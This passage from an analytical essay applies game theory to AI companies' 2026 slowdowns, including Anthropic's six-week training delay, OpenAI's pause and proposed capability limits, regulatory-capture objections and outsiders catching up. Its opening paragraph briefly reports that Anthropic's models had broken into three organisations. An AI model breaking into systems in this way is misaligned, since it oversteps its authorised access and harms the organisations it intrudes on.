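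Anthropic's August pause came closest to following a rival's slowdown. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training while OpenAI was recovering from its own accident. But Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which gave it a separate reason to pause, so there is no way to tell how much OpenAI's example mattered.

No other company seems to have joined OpenAI's pause in September. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Companies prepare releases for months, so these launches show that Anthropic and Google kept to their schedules, not that they took advantage of OpenAI's trouble.

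As far as outsiders can see, rivals kept their pace. None announced that it was speeding up or pausing to match. We would expect this in both games, because everyone expected OpenAI to start again as soon as it had repaired its defences, and a pause that will end in days offers no lasting restraint to join. If a rival had begun to slow down, that would have been good evidence for an assurance game, but the absence of such a rival is weak evidence against one.

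OpenAI put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), although Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. A company that wanted only to raise money fast would not have delayed, but OpenAI had large losses and two recent security failures, so it may also have doubted that investors would pay the price it wanted.

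### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay at the end of November is the most useful episode, because Amodei says no incident prompted it and the company was ahead of its rivals in revenue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as a first step towards rules that he wants Congress to impose on everyone. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

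The pause was partial, since smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

Under a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research that makes AI more capable. The law that Amodei proposes would impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. Anthropic has therefore accepted alone roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay that it would like every company to accept.

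In a one-off prisoner's dilemma with two choices, a company would not delay at all unless waiting served its own interest. In an assurance game where it doubted that its rivals would cooperate, it would also hold back very little. A partial step fits better with the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms choose how fast to go. It might also be a signal, since a company that intended to race would see no point in even a small delay. Six weeks is a fairly large delay to accept in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

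OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each new level, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, although rivals could learn from the figures. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results difficult to compare.

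Publishing the figures would let competitors see some of what OpenAI has built. OpenAI said it wanted something similar in return because it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. That concern is about p, its belief about its rivals. If it is sincere, it counts against the race being a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason as the evaluators do.

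On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reprinting Axios). No rival appears to have announced a delay in the days that followed. Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same, and by early December the question was still open.

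The question may stay open for some time. A company three months behind Anthropic could work at full speed through the whole delay and still be six weeks behind, so its conduct would not show which game it is in. Even if a rival was already level with Anthropic, outsiders might not learn whether it had joined the delay or pulled ahead until it released a model many months later.

The November essay also contains the closest thing to a chief executive's ranking of outcomes. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals. thezvi presumes that Amodei would not want an indefinite pause even if every relevant party joined it.

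Amodei seems to prefer continued development to a complete stop, even if he could fully trust rivals to stop too, which is deadlock. But he says he wants a slower pace and wants others to join, which fits an assurance game. These views are compatible, so a government that offered him a total ban because he sounds worried would misread his position.

He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. OpenAI goes further and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Taken literally, these promises don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's is hard to reconcile with its February policy of carrying on when it has no significant lead. Neither company has yet had to choose between such a promise and its position in the race.

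### The cartel objection

Many critics see all this as the leading companies trying to protect themselves. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits, especially if they sell one family of models, but that the many small makers of customised models can't. Fudenberg and Koh name the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow among the critics with similar worries.

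The point about fixed costs is valid but limited. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would take in that much revenue in about six hours at its latest rate, while a start-up with $20 million in sales could not afford it. A rule could avoid this problem by covering only the most capable models. Safety advocates reply that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

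Sacks's earlier charge of a cartel is more serious, because a joint slowdown would save the companies training costs whether or not they feared AI. Competition law also lets them offer to slow down without much commitment. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, so a company can propose collective limits knowing that nobody can hold it to them yet, though nothing prevents it from slowing down alone.

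The kind of rule the companies ask for is further evidence of their motives. Amodei considered a cap on computing power, which might have frozen Anthropic's lead, but preferred a ban on training or deploying models above a given level of capability without adequate safeguards, according to UA.News. Such a ban restricts the leader first and lets followers catch up. OpenAI's proposed levels would work similarly. Amodei also wants two things that a company seeking protection would oppose: states remaining free to pass stricter laws, and companies remaining liable for the harm they cause even if they have complied with the rules.

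In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of its senior lobbyists then promised to revise the text, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Anthropic may have become more willing to accommodate the states only after the draft became public.

Which companies supported the plan doesn't settle the matter either. If the plan would preserve the leader's advantage, companies that are behind should oppose it. Meta did, but Musk, whose company was also behind, endorsed it, though he expected research to continue anyway. OpenAI supported it while trailing Anthropic in revenue. But Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that these two companies dominate the frontier, and with such a lead over the rest, both might want to preserve the current ranking.

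The economist Alex Tabarrok, as summarised by UA.News, gives another reason to doubt the capture story. Real capture usually takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the AI debate is taking place in public before a wary audience. That is a fair point about how capture usually works, but the leaked bill shows that some of what happened in this case was also private.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei, whose company is winning it, set the pace. On this view, a government should write the rules. Amodei's plan, which gives government agencies the power to block models, meets the objection better than OpenAI's, which explains neither the government's role nor the penalty for breaking a limit.

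If the critics are even partly right, the companies' support for joint restraint is evidence only against deadlock, in which each company would rather everyone race (P) than everyone hold back (R). They could prefer joint restraint because it lowers their costs as easily as because they fear disaster.

### Companies outside any agreement

An agreement among the leading American companies would leave out Chinese developers, makers of open models and perhaps Meta. How much time could the members gain before outsiders caught up?

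Suppose an outsider is 12 months behind and keeps working at full speed while the members go at half speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the outsider draws level after 24 months. By then the members have made 12 months' worth of progress, so slowing down has gained them 12 months. If they had stopped completely, the outsider would have caught up after 12 months, and they would again have gained 12. Whatever reduced pace the members choose, the time they gain equals the outsider's starting gap.

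Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Epoch AI, using a different measure, estimated about four months for open models. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The leading companies could not gain that much time without losing their lead unless others slowed down too.

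Some outsiders might slow down too, because they advance partly by copying and would have less to copy. Governments could also hold them back, and Amodei's plan relies on this. He supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Distillation means training a model on a rival's answers. Export controls let the American companies slow down without trusting Chinese ones, but they make a later agreement with China harder.

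Anthropic's six-week delay was much shorter than even the four-month gap, so fear of outsiders was no reason to refuse it. A six-month pause would exceed that gap. This may be why the companies have been willing to delay a training run on their own but want a law, chip controls and a Chinese partner before attempting anything longer.

Open models add another difficulty because nobody can recall them after release. If a company releases one with dangerous capabilities, neither its later caution nor the caution of companies that held back makes any difference. This lowers R for the members of an agreement, however much they trust each other.
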